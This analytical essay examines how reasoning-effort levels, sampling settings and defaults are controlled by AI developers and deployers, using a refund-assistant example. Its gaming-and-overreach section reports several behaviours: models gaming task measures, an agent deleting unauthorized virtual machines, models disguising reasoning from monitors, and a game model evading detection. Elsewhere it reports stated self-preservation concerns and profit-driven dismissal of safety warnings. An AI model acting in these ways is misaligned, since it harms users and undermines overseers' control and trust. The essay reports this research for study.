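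The savings are better evidence. Even counting the cost of both attempts, the median saving was 25.3% on AIME, 41.5% on GPQA and 15.5% on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench, only four of the eight models became cheaper to run, and DeepSeek V4 Flash cost 88.3% more. The DeepSWE runs are a fairer comparison because every policy gets a second try after a failure. With GPT-5.6-sol, two tries at low effort solved 59.6% of tasks at $1.69 each, a try at low effort followed by one at "xhigh" solved 76.8% at $3.80, and two tries at "xhigh" solved 79.9% at $6.04.

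All of this assumes a reliable check. The travel company's satisfaction scorer would not work, because it would give a false promise made at low effort a high score and never trigger a retry. A program that compared the promised amount with the fare rules might work. Asking the model to pick its own effort level from the task description before starting work was not an adequate substitute, because it had no consistent advantage over choosing at random.

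### Gaming and overreach

Specification gaming means scoring well on a task's stated measure through actions the task's designers did not intend. More reasoning could reduce gaming if the model does it on impulse, because the model would have time to reconsider. But it could increase gaming if the model does it by working out what the measure rewards.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested both in eight settings with a built-in opportunity to cheat. In one, which resembles the refund desk, a customer service model has to end each conversation with a link for rating its performance. It games the measure if it leaves the link out more often for angry customers than for friendly ones. In another, the model has to summarize several articles, one of which is missing, and can pass an automatic check by inventing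 a summary of the missing article.

All six models in the comparison gamed more at high effort than at low, with the largest differences in OpenAI's models. But the error bars overlap for three of the six, and every model had at least one setting in which more effort reduced gaming. The two Claude models gamed most, or tied for most, with reasoning switched off. So the average effect of effort is weak and doesn't predict what will happen on a particular task.

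Reinforcement learning for reasoning had a larger effect. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models before and after this training and found that it raised the rate of gaming by 32% to 170%. Telling a model not to use a particular exploit lowered the rate in every model but one, whose rate was already low. This is easier than changing the effort level, but a deployer can forbid only the exploits it has thought of.

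Developers' own safety reports could settle more, since developers see how people use their models at each level. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) plots capability against reasoning effort but does not give separate rates of misbehavior for each level. OpenAI replayed its staff's coding sessions and found that GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, though such actions remained rare. In one case, staff had authorized the model to delete three virtual machines. It could not find them, so it deleted work on three others without asking. OpenAI suspects that part of the increase comes from the model's greater persistence at the highest reasoning efforts, which its staff use widely. It says that the successor model, GPT-6 Astra, is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions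 in browsing and workplace tests.

Longer reasoning can make a model easier to supervise. In OpenAI's tests, a second model that read the reasoning generally detected problems better as the reasoning grew longer. Longer reasoning was also harder for the model to disguise when asked to, and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in only 1.3% of cases at around 5,000 tokens. But OpenAI hides the reasoning text from its customers, so the benefit goes to OpenAI. A travel company that raises the effort level gets a more persistent model but cannot inspect the extra reasoning.

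More effort can also make a model more cautious without necessarily improving its conduct. *Lies We Can See* (2026) reports results from a deception game in which an "imposter" tries to eliminate the other players without exposing itself. At high effort, GPT-5-mini kept putting off its attacks until nobody was watching, and its win rate fell from 58% to 21% (based on 24 high-effort matches). It did less harm in the game because it was too careful about getting caught.

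### When longer reasoning lowered accuracy

The idea that more reasoning could make a model worse drew wide attention before the current models existed. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which accuracy fell as reasoning grew longer. In the simplest, they told the model that it had an apple and an orange, added irrelevant probabilities or code, and asked how many fruits it had. In other tasks, the model had to predict students' grades from data with misleading features or solve logic puzzles with many interlocking clues.

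With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 almost always answered "two". With extended reasoning, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% when the distractions were probabilities, and to about 80% when they were code. OpenAI's o3 stayed fairly steady with the probability distractions and improved with the code ones. In the grades task, adding a few worked examples to the prompt largely removed the problem. There was no such decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks.

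The experiments used two methods. In one, the researchers changed the model's effort setting. In the other, the model answered each question five times without any instruction about length, and the researchers compared its shorter answers with its longer ones. On the logic puzzles, o3-mini improved when the researchers raised its effort setting, but with no instruction about length, its longer answers were worse than its shorter ones. A long answer may be a sign that the model was already failing to solve the problem, so the second result doesn't show that a higher setting would make answers worse.

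Gema and colleagues also ran questionnaires on safety-related attitudes. Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more concern for its own preservation when it reasoned for longer, but a model that states a preference may not act on it.

Later results limit how widely the 2025 findings apply. On AIME, seven of the eight newer models that Sun and colleagues tested did best, or tied for best, at their highest effort level, and the eighth dropped only two points. But in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a 2026 comparison of AI agents that Sun and colleagues cite, higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs.

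### Refusals and judgment

A model that thinks before answering has a chance to notice that a request is harmful, or that an alarming request is innocent. A real improvement in judgment would therefore produce both fewer harmful answers and fewer needless refusals.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) looked for this improvement in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* They gave four open models 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless requests, with thinking on and off. The models handled between 70% and 97% of requests the same way in both settings, and no model improved on both harmful and harmless requests. With thinking on, three models complied more often with both kinds of request, while the fourth, gpt-oss-20b, refused more of both.

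The decision to refuse or comply seemed largely fixed before the models wrote any reasoning. A simple classifier that read a model's internal state at the first reasoning token predicted whether the final answer would be a refusal, with up to 88% accuracy when refusals and compliant answers counted equally. Once a model had written a fifth of its reasoning, different continuations rarely led to different decisions. Ri and colleagues point out that an early decision isn't in itself a fault, because some requests are easy to judge immediately.

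Effort made a much larger difference when the harm was hard to see. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, tested requests whose harmful purpose becomes clear only when the model combines pieces of information from different parts of a text. Models that nearly always refused the same requests in plain form often complied with these. For gpt-oss-120b, raising the effort level reduced the problem considerably:

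| Share of safe responses, gpt-oss-120b | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short text | 72% | 91% | 92% |
| Long text (64,000 tokens) | 12% | 40% | 63% |

Even at high effort, the model fulfilled more than a third of the harmful requests in long texts. The definition of "safe" is also generous, since it includes every response short of complete fulfilment. The reasoning of the smaller gpt-oss-20b suggests why effort helped. That model failed to recognize the harm in 72.7% of cases at low effort and 13.0% at high effort.

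These results are compatible with those of Ri and colleagues. More thinking adds little when the harm is plain from the request, because a model can decide immediately. When the model first has to work out what the request amounts to, a low effort level can leave it too little reasoning to do that and also decide whether to comply. However, Fu and colleagues did not measure how often each effort level led to refusals of harmless requests, so part of the gain may come from the model refusing more requests of every kind.

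Effort may also affect how a model handles pressure from the business that deploys it. In *The Profit Alignment Problem*, Eric So (2026) had eight models review documents for a fictional manufacturer. In one document, workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, while a safety coordinator offered reassurance. When the models were also instructed to maximize profitability, they dismissed such warnings more often, by 6.8 percentage points on average and by 20.7 points for OpenAI's o4-mini.

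In a follow-up, the effect on o4-mini was about 20 points at low and default reasoning effort and 3 points at high. This result is preliminary, according to So. Each combination of conditions had only ten trials, and the models that had resisted the instruction in the main experiment resisted it at every effort level. If the result holds up, a deployer that chooses low effort to save money could also make a susceptible model more willing to put profit ahead of a safety warning.

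### Neither end of the scale is safe

A regulator that capped effort at "low" would remove some opportunities for gaming and overreach, but would leave models like gpt-oss-120b much more likely to miss harm spread through a long document. A minimum of "high" would have the opposite effects and would raise the cost of tasks that need little thought. On this evidence, neither the lowest nor the highest effort is safe in general, and the right level depends on the model, the task, and whether someone can check the result. The section on users discusses a further consideration, which is what a model can do for a malicious user at large token budgets.

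Safety tests therefore need to cover the reasoning levels at which people will use the model. For an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI tested capabilities at maximum effort. It ran its safety evaluations, such as those for disallowed content and mental health, at the lowest reasoning settings it deploys, because these account for the vast majority of use. Testing at low settings is a sensible way to find refusals that fail when the model thinks too little. It is less likely to reveal misbehavior that grows with persistence, such as deleting the wrong machines, so a deployer that runs a coding agent at "xhigh" needs safety results from that level.

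## Control by the developer

A developer that runs a closed model decides which settings exist, which values they accept and what the defaults are. In late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all let customers choose roughly how much a model reasons, and the model determines the exact amount. The three companies differ more on temperature and related settings.

### What customers can set

OpenAI has seven effort values: "none", "minimal", "low", "medium", "high", "xhigh" and "max". GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, does not support the lowest two and defaults to "medium". OpenAI suggests "low" for customer support, the value the travel company chose for its refund assistant. OpenAI advises customers to use "xhigh" only if their own tests show a clear benefit.

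A separate switch turns on "pro" mode, in which the model does more work on a request at any effort level. *Reasoning models*, an earlier OpenAI guide from the GPT-5.5 period, lists pro as a separate model. OpenAI now bills the extra tokens at the model's ordinary rate, but describes the extra work only as "more model work". That could mean longer reasoning, several attempts or a selection among attempts. The difference matters because selection with an imperfect scorer is subject to the winner's curse.

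Customers can also cap the tokens in a response, and hidden reasoning counts towards the cap. OpenAI recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens at first, far more than the refund assistant's 2,000 per draft. A customer whose cap cuts off the answer still pays for the reasoning. If a customer raises the effort level partway through a conversation, later responses still show the original level, so a log copied from those responses would be wrong.

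Anthropic has changed its controls more. *Extended thinking* describes the older system, in which a customer set a thinking budget of at least 1,024 tokens and the model reasoned on every request. The budget was a target, and only the separate limit on total output was strict. Anthropic has deprecated these budgets on its 4.6 models, and Claude 4.7 and later models reject them. Anthropic's example of a converted request replaces a budget of 10,000 tokens with an effort level of "high".

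The replacement, adaptive thinking, lets the model decide whether and how much to reason. At "max" effort, Anthropic places no constraint on the depth of reasoning, while at "low" the model skips reasoning on simple tasks. Customers could still switch thinking off on Claude Opus 5 at "high" effort or below. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* describes thinking as "always on" in the newer model, so customers can no longer switch it off, though the model may still decide not to reason.

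Prompts that ask for less thinking have become less effective. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, a line such as "answer directly without deliberating" usually worked on Claude Fable 5.1, but in Anthropic's tests it did not stop Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above. Anyone typing a message can add such a line, but only the business that sends the request can lower the effort level, so the change takes a little control away from users. At the highest effort levels, Fable 5.2 may also start subagents, which are further model runs, to review its work, and these can account for a large part of a session's cost.

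Google made a similar change. Its Gemini 2.5 models took a token budget, and Gemini 3 introduced levels that Google describes as relative guidelines with no guaranteed number of tokens.

| Setting | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning levels | Seven in all; each model accepts some | Five on Claude Fable 5.2 | Three on Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| Token budget for reasoning | Not offered | Up to the 4.6 models | On Gemini 2.5 |
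| Switching reasoning off | Not on GPT-6.2 Astra | Not on Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.2 | Not on Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Temperature | Generally fixed on reasoning models up to GPT-5.2 | Fixed from Opus 4.7 on | Adjustable, but Google strongly recommends 1.0 |
| Reasoning text | Summary on request | Summary on request | Summary on request |

Anthropic and Google have replaced numerical reasoning budgets with a few levels, and the model now decides more about how much to reason. OpenAI's reasoning models have used levels since o1 in 2024. Customers have lost less precision than it might seem, because Anthropic's budgets were never exact. They still have some numerical controls, including the cap on total output and Anthropic's advisory task budgets.

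Developers are also raising the minimum amount of reasoning that customers can set. A customer who cannot switch reasoning off may have to pay for some of it, but the total bill won't necessarily be higher, because an agent that doesn't reason may make more calls.

### The withdrawal of sampling settings

Besides temperature, developers have traditionally offered two settings that limit which tokens a model can choose. Top_k keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top_p keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. If four tokens have probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, a top_k of 2 keeps the first two, and a top_p of 0.9 keeps the first three.

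Anthropic narrowed these choices in stages. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 2025, it stopped customers from setting both temperature and top_p in the same request. From Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, it rejected any non-default value for temperature, top_p or top_k. For a later model on Amazon's cloud, the only temperature a customer can send is 1.0, the only top_p is 0.99, and top_k is not available, according to AWS's page *Claude Fable 5.1*.

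OpenAI restricts the same settings. Users of its developer forum compiled a table of models up to GPT-5.2 in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*. The general rule was that reasoning models accept no sampling settings, but GPT-5.2 accepted temperature and top_p when its reasoning effort was "none". If that condition still applies, customers cannot set the temperature of GPT-6.2 Astra, because it rejects "none".

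Some customers had relied on these settings. In *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, a programmer asks how to get nearly repeatable output without a temperature of zero, and complains that the change came without a transition period. The coding tool Cursor kept sending a temperature to Opus 4.7 through Amazon's Bedrock service after requests could no longer include one. In *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*, a Cursor staff member calls this a bug on Cursor's side.

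Withdrawing the temperature setting does little to limit optimization pressure. The refund assistant's drafts still vary at a fixed temperature of 1.0, so the travel company can generate 512 drafts and send the one with the highest satisfaction score. Fixing the temperature has one safety benefit. If the company has measured how often the highest-scoring of eight drafts makes a false promise, nobody can invalidate that figure by raising the temperature, although a new version of the model still could.

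Developers explain some of their restrictions but not others:

- **Adaptive thinking:** Anthropic says that it suits workloads that mix easy and hard requests, and long tasks in which the right amount of reasoning varies from step to step.
- **Stored reasoning:** OpenAI deletes a model's earlier reasoning from a conversation if the customer switches to another model family or a less capable model. It calls this a safeguard against distillation, the practice of training one model on another's output.
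- **Sampling settings:** The migration guide for Fable 5.2 tells customers to omit temperature, top_p and top_k, but gives no reason.

Possible reasons for fixing the sampling settings are that the models work best at the temperature used in training, that unusual values weaken refusals, or that a single configuration is cheaper to run. Preventing distillation may be another, since OpenAI gives that reason for a different restriction. These are guesses, but the actual reason affects who should control the setting. Everyone benefits from a fixed value if unusual temperatures weaken refusals, but a deployer has good grounds to ask for the setting back if the purpose is to save the developer money.

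### What the developer knows and can change

One argument for developer control is that the developer knows how the model was trained. Some developers build effort levels into reinforcement learning, as Sun and colleagues describe, so only the developer knows which values the model encountered and what was rewarded at each. Offering customers a few named levels, instead of letting them enter any number, prevents them from choosing a value the model wasn't trained to handle.

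But the developer doesn't know what the customer wants done or what a mistake would cost. Anthropic may know that "medium" effort produces good letters on average, but not that a false promise costs the travel company $400 or that the company's scorer gives such promises higher scores. Developers concede much of this in their instructions. OpenAI tells customers to base their use of "xhigh" on their own tests, and Anthropic tells those moving to Fable 5.2 to compare effort levels again on their own evaluations.

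Adaptive thinking is a partial solution because the model has access to each request. Sun and colleagues found that models were poor at choosing an effort level before starting work, but adaptive thinking may do better because the model can adjust its effort as it works. The model still doesn't have access to the deployer's scorer or the other seven drafts.

Another argument for developer control is that withdrawing settings keeps the number of configurations to test manageable. If Anthropic let customers combine five effort levels with five temperatures and four values of top_p, it would have 100 configurations to test for each model, instead of five with effort levels alone. Many would go untested, and a deployer might not discover a dangerous one until it was in use.

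This argument depends on how well the developer has tested the levels it still sells, and OpenAI's August 2026 safety evaluations used the lowest ones. A level's name is also a poor guide to what the developer tested. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 tends to think more per turn than Opus 5 at the same level, especially at "xhigh" and "max", so test results for Opus 5 at "xhigh" are weak evidence about Opus 5.5 at "xhigh". A developer that cites its tests to justify control should publish results for each level it offers.

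The developer can also act for all customers at once. If OpenAI found that the "max" setting made a model delete files without permission, it could stop accepting it everywhere within hours. A deployer could protect only its own product, and might not hear about the problem until something similar happened there.

The same power also spreads the developer's mistakes, often without any visible failure. Anthropic warns that a request that doesn't set an effort level runs at "medium" on Opus 5.5 and at "high" on Fable 5.2. The request succeeds on both models, and the customer notices only a different cost, speed or result. Anthropic also moved everyone who had not chosen a level in its coding tool, Claude Code, to "xhigh", a change the next section discusses.

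Developers usually make such changes when they release a new model, and customers can stay on the old one for a while. AWS, for example, promises not to retire Fable 5.1 before September 2027. The overlap gives deployers time to test a new default before they switch. But if a developer withdraws a risky setting only from new models, customers who stay on old ones still have it.

The developer's knowledge and reach are therefore a better reason to let it set limits and make emergency changes than to let it choose how hard the system optimizes in each task. They also matter only if the developer uses its power for the customer's benefit, and it has commercial reasons not to.

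### Selling more computation

Economists would expect a seller that charges by the token to prefer selling more tokens. Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Games*, model a market in which providers choose how much computation to use on each kind of task and customers pay for it. If q is what an average answer is worth to the customer, p its price and c the cost of producing it, then for each answer

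customer's gain = q − p

provider's profit = p − c

total benefit = q − c.

The price doesn't affect the total because it only moves money from one side to the other. The amount of computation that is best for both sides together maximizes q − c. But a provider maximizes its profit per answer multiplied by its share of the market. Under the model's assumptions, profit per answer always rises with computation, so the provider wants to use as much as it can without losing customers.

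The paper illustrates this with two providers that each charge 25% more than their costs, and a customer who values each percentage point of accuracy at 2 cents. The first provider's answers are 70% accurate with low computation, at a cost of $0.25, and 90% accurate with high computation, at a cost of $1. The second provider can reach 50% accuracy at a cost of $0.50 or 95% at a cost of $10. After the markup, the second provider's best offer leaves the customer about 38 cents better off.

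| First provider | Worth to customer | Cost | Price | Customer's gain | Profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low computation | $1.40 | $0.25 | $0.31 | $1.09 | $0.06 | $1.15 |
| High computation | $1.80 | $1.00 | $1.25 | $0.55 | $0.25 | $0.80 |
| Low computation, through the proposed auction | $1.40 | $0.25 | $0.90 | $0.50 | $0.65 | $1.15 |

The customer prefers the first provider in either mode, so that provider chooses high computation and quadruples its profit. The customer loses 54 cents compared with low computation, while the provider gains only 19. If the second provider could leave the customer more than 55 cents better off, the first would have to return to low computation to keep the sale. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove more generally that when customers always take the best offer, the strongest provider wins the whole market and uses the most computation that still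 beats the best offer any rival could make.

They also prove that if providers keep changing their levels one at a time, each to increase its own profit, the market eventually settles. They measure the waste in this outcome by dividing the highest possible total benefit by the total benefit in the settled market. Economists call this ratio the price of anarchy, and a value of 1 means no waste.

In one simulation, nine small Llama and Qwen models competed to answer school mathematics problems, using best-of-n with up to 64 candidates. The ratio was 1.19, so 16% of the possible benefit was lost. With three small reasoning models, the loss was only about 0.6%. The second figure is more relevant to reasoning effort, but it comes from a rough imitation of an effort setting, which the models lacked. The team generated 32 answers to each question, sorted them by length into five groups and treated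 each group as an effort level.

Both figures also depend on prices and values the team chose, such as 0.8 cents per percentage point of accuracy. They show that competition may not lead to the best amount of computation, but they don't measure how much today's customers overpay. The theory also assumes that more computation never makes answers worse on average, but beyond a hacking threshold, a customer could pay more for a worse answer.

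### The proposed auction

As a remedy, Artola Velasco and colleagues propose an auction run by an outside platform. A customer submits sample tasks, and each provider chooses an amount of computation, estimates how good its answers will be and names a price. The platform picks the offer with the largest difference between the value of its answers and its price. The customer then pays the winner the value of its answers minus that difference for the second-best offer.

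The winner's own bid does not affect its payment, so no provider can profit by bidding above its cost. Each does best by choosing the amount of computation that maximizes q − c and bidding its true cost. In the example, the second provider would offer low computation at $0.50, a gain of $0.50 for the customer. The first would win with low computation and receive $1.40 − $0.50 = $0.90.

The total benefit rises from $0.80 to $1.15, but the customer gets $0.50, slightly less than in the ordinary market. The provider gets the whole improvement because the auction guarantees the customer only what the second-best offer would have given. Customers gained in the simulations, where competition was closer. With best-of-n, the number of candidates fell from 16 to 2, customers' benefit rose by 29%, and providers' profit fell by 28%. With the reasoning models, computation stayed the same, customers gained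 2.8%, and providers' profit tripled.

This kind of auction also needs a reliable measure of quality. A platform can run tests on code, but for the refund desk it would need the travel company's records of what each customer was owed. If it used the satisfaction scorer instead, it would reward the provider whose model made the most attractive false promises. Bidders might also collude, according to the paper, and the team has not yet tried the auction in a real market.

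### Rationing and the choice of defaults

The market model, in which the provider chooses the amount of computation, fits some settings better than others. On OpenAI's and Anthropic's services, the customer chooses the effort level, but the developer sets the default and decides what each level means. Adaptive thinking gives the developer more freedom because the customer no longer specifies a number of tokens. Customers would find it hard to tell if developers used this freedom to inflate bills, though this does not show that developers do so.

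A developer can also have an incentive to lower the default effort level. A subscriber who pays a flat monthly fee costs the developer more with every extra token, and when the developer is short of chips, heavy use by one customer means turning others away. Suppose it can produce 100 million tokens an hour, and each request uses 10,000 tokens at "high" and 5,000 at "medium". Lowering the default from "high" to "medium" lets it serve 20,000 requests an hour instead of 10,000. At a fixed price per token, the revenue is the same but fewer customers leave, though some may get worse answers without knowing why.

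Neither motive fully explains Anthropic's recent decisions. The lower default for Opus 5.5 reduces computation, and Anthropic cut the price of output from $25 to $20 per million tokens. But the model thinks more at each level than its predecessor, so a customer's bill could go up or down. For the more expensive Fable 5.2, Anthropic keeps a default of "high" but allows each customer tier fewer tokens than it does for Opus 5.5. That would make sense if capacity were scarce, although the guide doesn't mention a shortage.

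A deployer can protect itself by setting the effort level explicitly and measuring the cost per successful task before and after each model change, but it cannot check whether the developer chose a default to improve quality, raise revenue or conserve computing capacity. Developers could make their motives easier to judge by publishing the tests behind each default, including average tokens per task.

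### Open-weight models

All of these powers depend on the developer running the model. Once the developer publishes the weights, it can recommend a temperature, a reasoning limit or a number of candidates, but it cannot enforce any of them. A license could forbid some uses of the settings, but the developer would not see how others run the model.

The numerical controls that Anthropic and Google have withdrawn are still available for such models. Docker's software, which runs models on a customer's own machines, accepts an exact token count for reasoning, a named level that it converts into tokens, or no limit. If the customer chooses nothing, the software that runs the model sets the default. Customers can also choose the number of candidates and the scorer for best-of-n. Artola Velasco and colleagues drew 64 candidates from Llama and Qwen models, Yu and colleagues drew 512 from a Llama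 model, and both teams chose their own scorers.

After releasing a model's weights, the developer can still help users by publishing the sampling values it used in training, the effort levels it tested and the failures it found. Its training also shapes how downloaded copies behave. Kimi K3, for example, learned to keep within a token budget, so it should tend to stay within similar limits until somebody retrains it. But if the developer discovers that a high reasoning limit leads to destructive actions, it can only issue a warning and a new version. It cannot change the copies that people have already downloaded.

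Many customers rent open-weight models from a hosting company instead of running the models themselves. The host can fix the temperature or cap the reasoning, as Anthropic does with Claude, even if the host knows nothing about how the model was trained. But its customers can avoid these limits more easily than Anthropic's can, because they can use the same model through another host or run it themselves.

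That possibility also weakens limits on closed models. If OpenAI capped reasoning effort, a customer who wanted more could switch to any open-weight model that was good enough for the task. Such a cap would work best on tasks that only the strongest closed models can do. Refund letters don't require one of those models, so a travel company could run an open-weight model itself and generate as many drafts as it could afford.

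## Control by the deployer

Within the limits the developer sets, the deployer chooses the settings for everyone who uses its product. It also adds parts that neither the developer nor the user sees. In the refund assistant, these are the eight drafts, the satisfaction scorer and the cap of 2,000 tokens per draft.

### Choices inside the product

The maker of a product often sets the default effort level. The coding tool Kiro runs OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models at "high" unless the user picks another level. Sometimes it isn't clear that anyone chose the setting deliberately. N3squik, in *How to Control Reasoning Effort*, asked Vapi, a platform for building voice agents, whether customers could turn on reasoning for gpt-oss-120b. The reply on Vapi's support forum was that customers had no such option and that Vapi sent its requests with reasoning off, possibly because of how it handled default settings.

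A bug fix can also set the default effort level. In June 2026, a programmer posting as charlesvien reported that 142 requests to Claude Fable 5 had failed in one day. If a user had not set an effort level, the product tried to switch thinking off, which Fable 5 doesn't allow. The programmer proposed a default of "high" for every model with effort levels, which would also have changed how much work the other models did. Another possible fix was a default of "medium" for Fable 5 alone.

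Retry loops are harder to notice. Suppose the travel company's system keeps writing drafts until one ranks in the top 10% for predicted satisfaction. Drafts with false promises fill the top 1%, so they make up 10% of the accepted drafts. With unlimited retries, this is the quantilizer described earlier, with the 10% pass mark as q. A spending limit changes the result. The table compares unlimited retries with a limit of eight drafts, after which an employee takes over the case.

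| Pass mark | Average drafts, no limit | False promises sent, no limit | False promises sent, limit of eight | Cases for staff, limit of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 10 | 10% | 5.7% | 43% |
| Top 2% | 50 | 50% | 7.5% | 85% |

A stricter pass mark makes false promises five times as common without a limit, but only about a third more common with the limit. A manager who later raised the limit to save staff time would remove much of this protection without changing the model, the scorer or the pass mark.

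### The case for deployer control

The deployer usually knows what its product is for. Anthropic sets each model's default effort to match what most people would want to spend on a task (Hallie, 2026, *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*), but a travel company whose product writes refund letters has to plan only for those letters.

The deployer's advantage in knowing the task shrinks as the product becomes more general. People use Claude Code both to rename variables and to look for security holes, which call for different levels of effort. Vapi's customers build agents for businesses that Vapi doesn't run. In such cases the customer knows more about the task than the deployer does, which is a reason to let the customer change the effort level.

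A deployer can also test settings on its own cases, as Anthropic's *Migration guide* advises. The travel company could do this with its booking records.

Small deployers will find such tests difficult. A company needs about 2,900 tasks at each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 80% to 77%, at the usual 5% significance level. It may need fewer if it runs the same tasks at both settings. A small agency with 50 refund requests a week would take more than a year to collect that many, and somebody would have to check the replies. The agency is more likely to leave the setting alone, so in practice the developer chooses it.

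The strongest argument for control by the deployer is that the safe number of drafts depends on the scorer's errors, and the deployer can replace the scorer at any time. A number chosen by the developer could become unsafe the next time the travel company updated its scorer. It makes sense for the same party to choose the scorer and the number of drafts, and only the deployer can choose both.

### The deployer's own interests

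Owning the scorer also lets the deployer decide what counts as a good reply. The travel company could replace predicted satisfaction with the predicted chance that the customer drops the claim. Drawing more drafts would then lead to more discouraging letters, even to customers who are owed money. A companionship app could rank replies by how likely the user is to keep chatting. In both cases the company may have an accurate scorer and tune the number of drafts perfectly, but it would be doing so to maximize its own revenue. The section on harm covers the deployer's legal duties.

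Deployers also want to save time and money. OpenAI's ChatGPT once used a router, a program that decided whether a reasoning model should answer each message. On December 11, 2025, OpenAI removed the router for free users and subscribers to its cheap Go plan, who then got GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected a reasoning model themselves. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributes the change to cost. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said that these users preferred the standard chat experience. Both explanations could be true, since faster answers usually cost less to produce.

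The router had also sent messages that showed signs of psychological distress to models designed to handle them, and free and Go users lost this safeguard. OpenAI justified the change by saying that GPT-5.2 Instant scored better on safety benchmarks. That may be a good reason, but few users would have known the safeguard existed. The default for free and Go users is now GPT-5.6 Luna, which OpenAI describes as the fastest and cheapest model in its family.

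### The Claude Code default

In spring 2026, Anthropic changed the default effort level in Claude Code and then reversed the change. Anthropic develops the models, but here it acted as a deployer. Claude Code sends an effort level to the model with each request, and the product team picks the level for users who haven't chosen one. The change did not affect customers who called the same models directly through Anthropic's API.

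Claude Code began offering Claude Opus 4.6 in February with effort set to "high" by default. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, users then complained that the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen, and that it used too many tokens. In Anthropic's internal tests, "medium" effort produced slightly less intelligent results with much shorter waits on most tasks. It also avoided the occasional very long waits and made users' allowances last longer. On March 4, Anthropic made "medium" the default for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and explained why in a dialog inside the program.

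Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, defended the decision on the forum Hacker News under the name bcherny. He called the new level a "sweet spot" for most users. He said Anthropic tries not to change settings on users' behalf but had considered this change important. The dialog let users opt out, and the program displayed the effort level the first few times they opened it. One user replied that they had noticed nothing until the output quality collapsed, and that they lost perhaps a day of work as a result.

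Soon after the change, users began reporting that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic added startup notices and an effort selector, and brought back "ultrathink", a keyword that requests more reasoning for a single message. Most users still kept the "medium" default. On April 7, Anthropic restored "high" as the default, and later called the March decision "the wrong tradeoff".

Nine days later it released Opus 4.7 with a default of "xhigh" in Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code*, existing users who had never set a level moved to "xhigh" automatically. Someone who used the latest Opus model and never changed the setting therefore went from "high" to "medium", back to "high", and then to "xhigh" in about six weeks.

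Two other faults from the same period make it harder to judge the effect of the default. Neither changed the effort level.

| Change in Claude Code | Introduced | Corrected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort of "medium" | March 4 | April 7 | Less reasoning for anyone who kept the default |
| Clearing old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour | March 26 | April 10 | A bug repeated the clearing on every later turn, so the model seemed forgetful and repetitive |
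| An instruction to write less | April 16 | April 20 | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

Complaints from late March onwards could therefore have several causes. In *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, Nolan (2026) quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, describing two weeks of sloppy work from Claude Code with effort set to "max". A lower default effort level can't explain that, but the bug that cleared old reasoning might.

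The most widely shared criticism was an analysis that appears to be by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chipmaker AMD. It found that Claude Code had begun to read fewer files before editing. This started in late February, before the default changed. Cherny replied that Anthropic had stopped displaying the model's reasoning in February, so the saved transcripts may have made the model appear to reason less.

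At first, neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the reported problems. The instruction to write less had passed several weeks of internal tests, and Anthropic found the 3% drop only when it ran a wider set of evaluations. A deployer with far more data than the travel company can still miss a loss of quality if its tests don't resemble its users' work. Anthropic has since promised broader evaluations and gradual rollouts for any change that might reduce the model's intelligence.

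### Notice, motive and the ability to refuse

Critics accused Anthropic of making the change quietly. A spokesperson answered that the company had listed it in the changelog, its running record of updates, and Cherny pointed to the dialog. According to Nolan, many users still felt the company hadn't highlighted it. Users can learn from a dialog that a level has changed, but not how much worse their own projects will go. "Slightly lower intelligence" could describe a loss of one task in a hundred or one in ten, so Anthropic could have helped by publishing its test results.

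Nolan reported in April that Pro subscribers could not change the effort level from the new default in Claude's desktop app or in Cowork, another Anthropic product. The Claude app now has an effort menu, in which Anthropic marks the recommended level as "Default".

Many users and some competitors suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power. The company had suffered outages, tightened usage limits at peak hours and announced fewer large data center deals than some rivals. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* reports that the company denied the change was related to computing constraints or to Mythos, a stronger model it was testing.

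Anthropic said it made the decision partly to save tokens, so that users' allowances would last longer. Saving tokens also freed capacity for Anthropic, so a shortage of capacity would have led to the same default. The reversal in April increased the use of computation, which counts somewhat against the theory that a shortage drove the decision. Outsiders can't settle the question without data on Anthropic's capacity.

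### What a default decides

The default setting decides how hard the system works for every user who doesn't change it. Most Claude Code users kept "medium" even after Anthropic made the control more visible. Some may have preferred it and others probably never thought about it, but we can't tell which from the fact that they kept it. Anthropic could test this by randomly assigning new users different defaults. If most of them kept the level they started with, keeping a default would be weak evidence of what users want.

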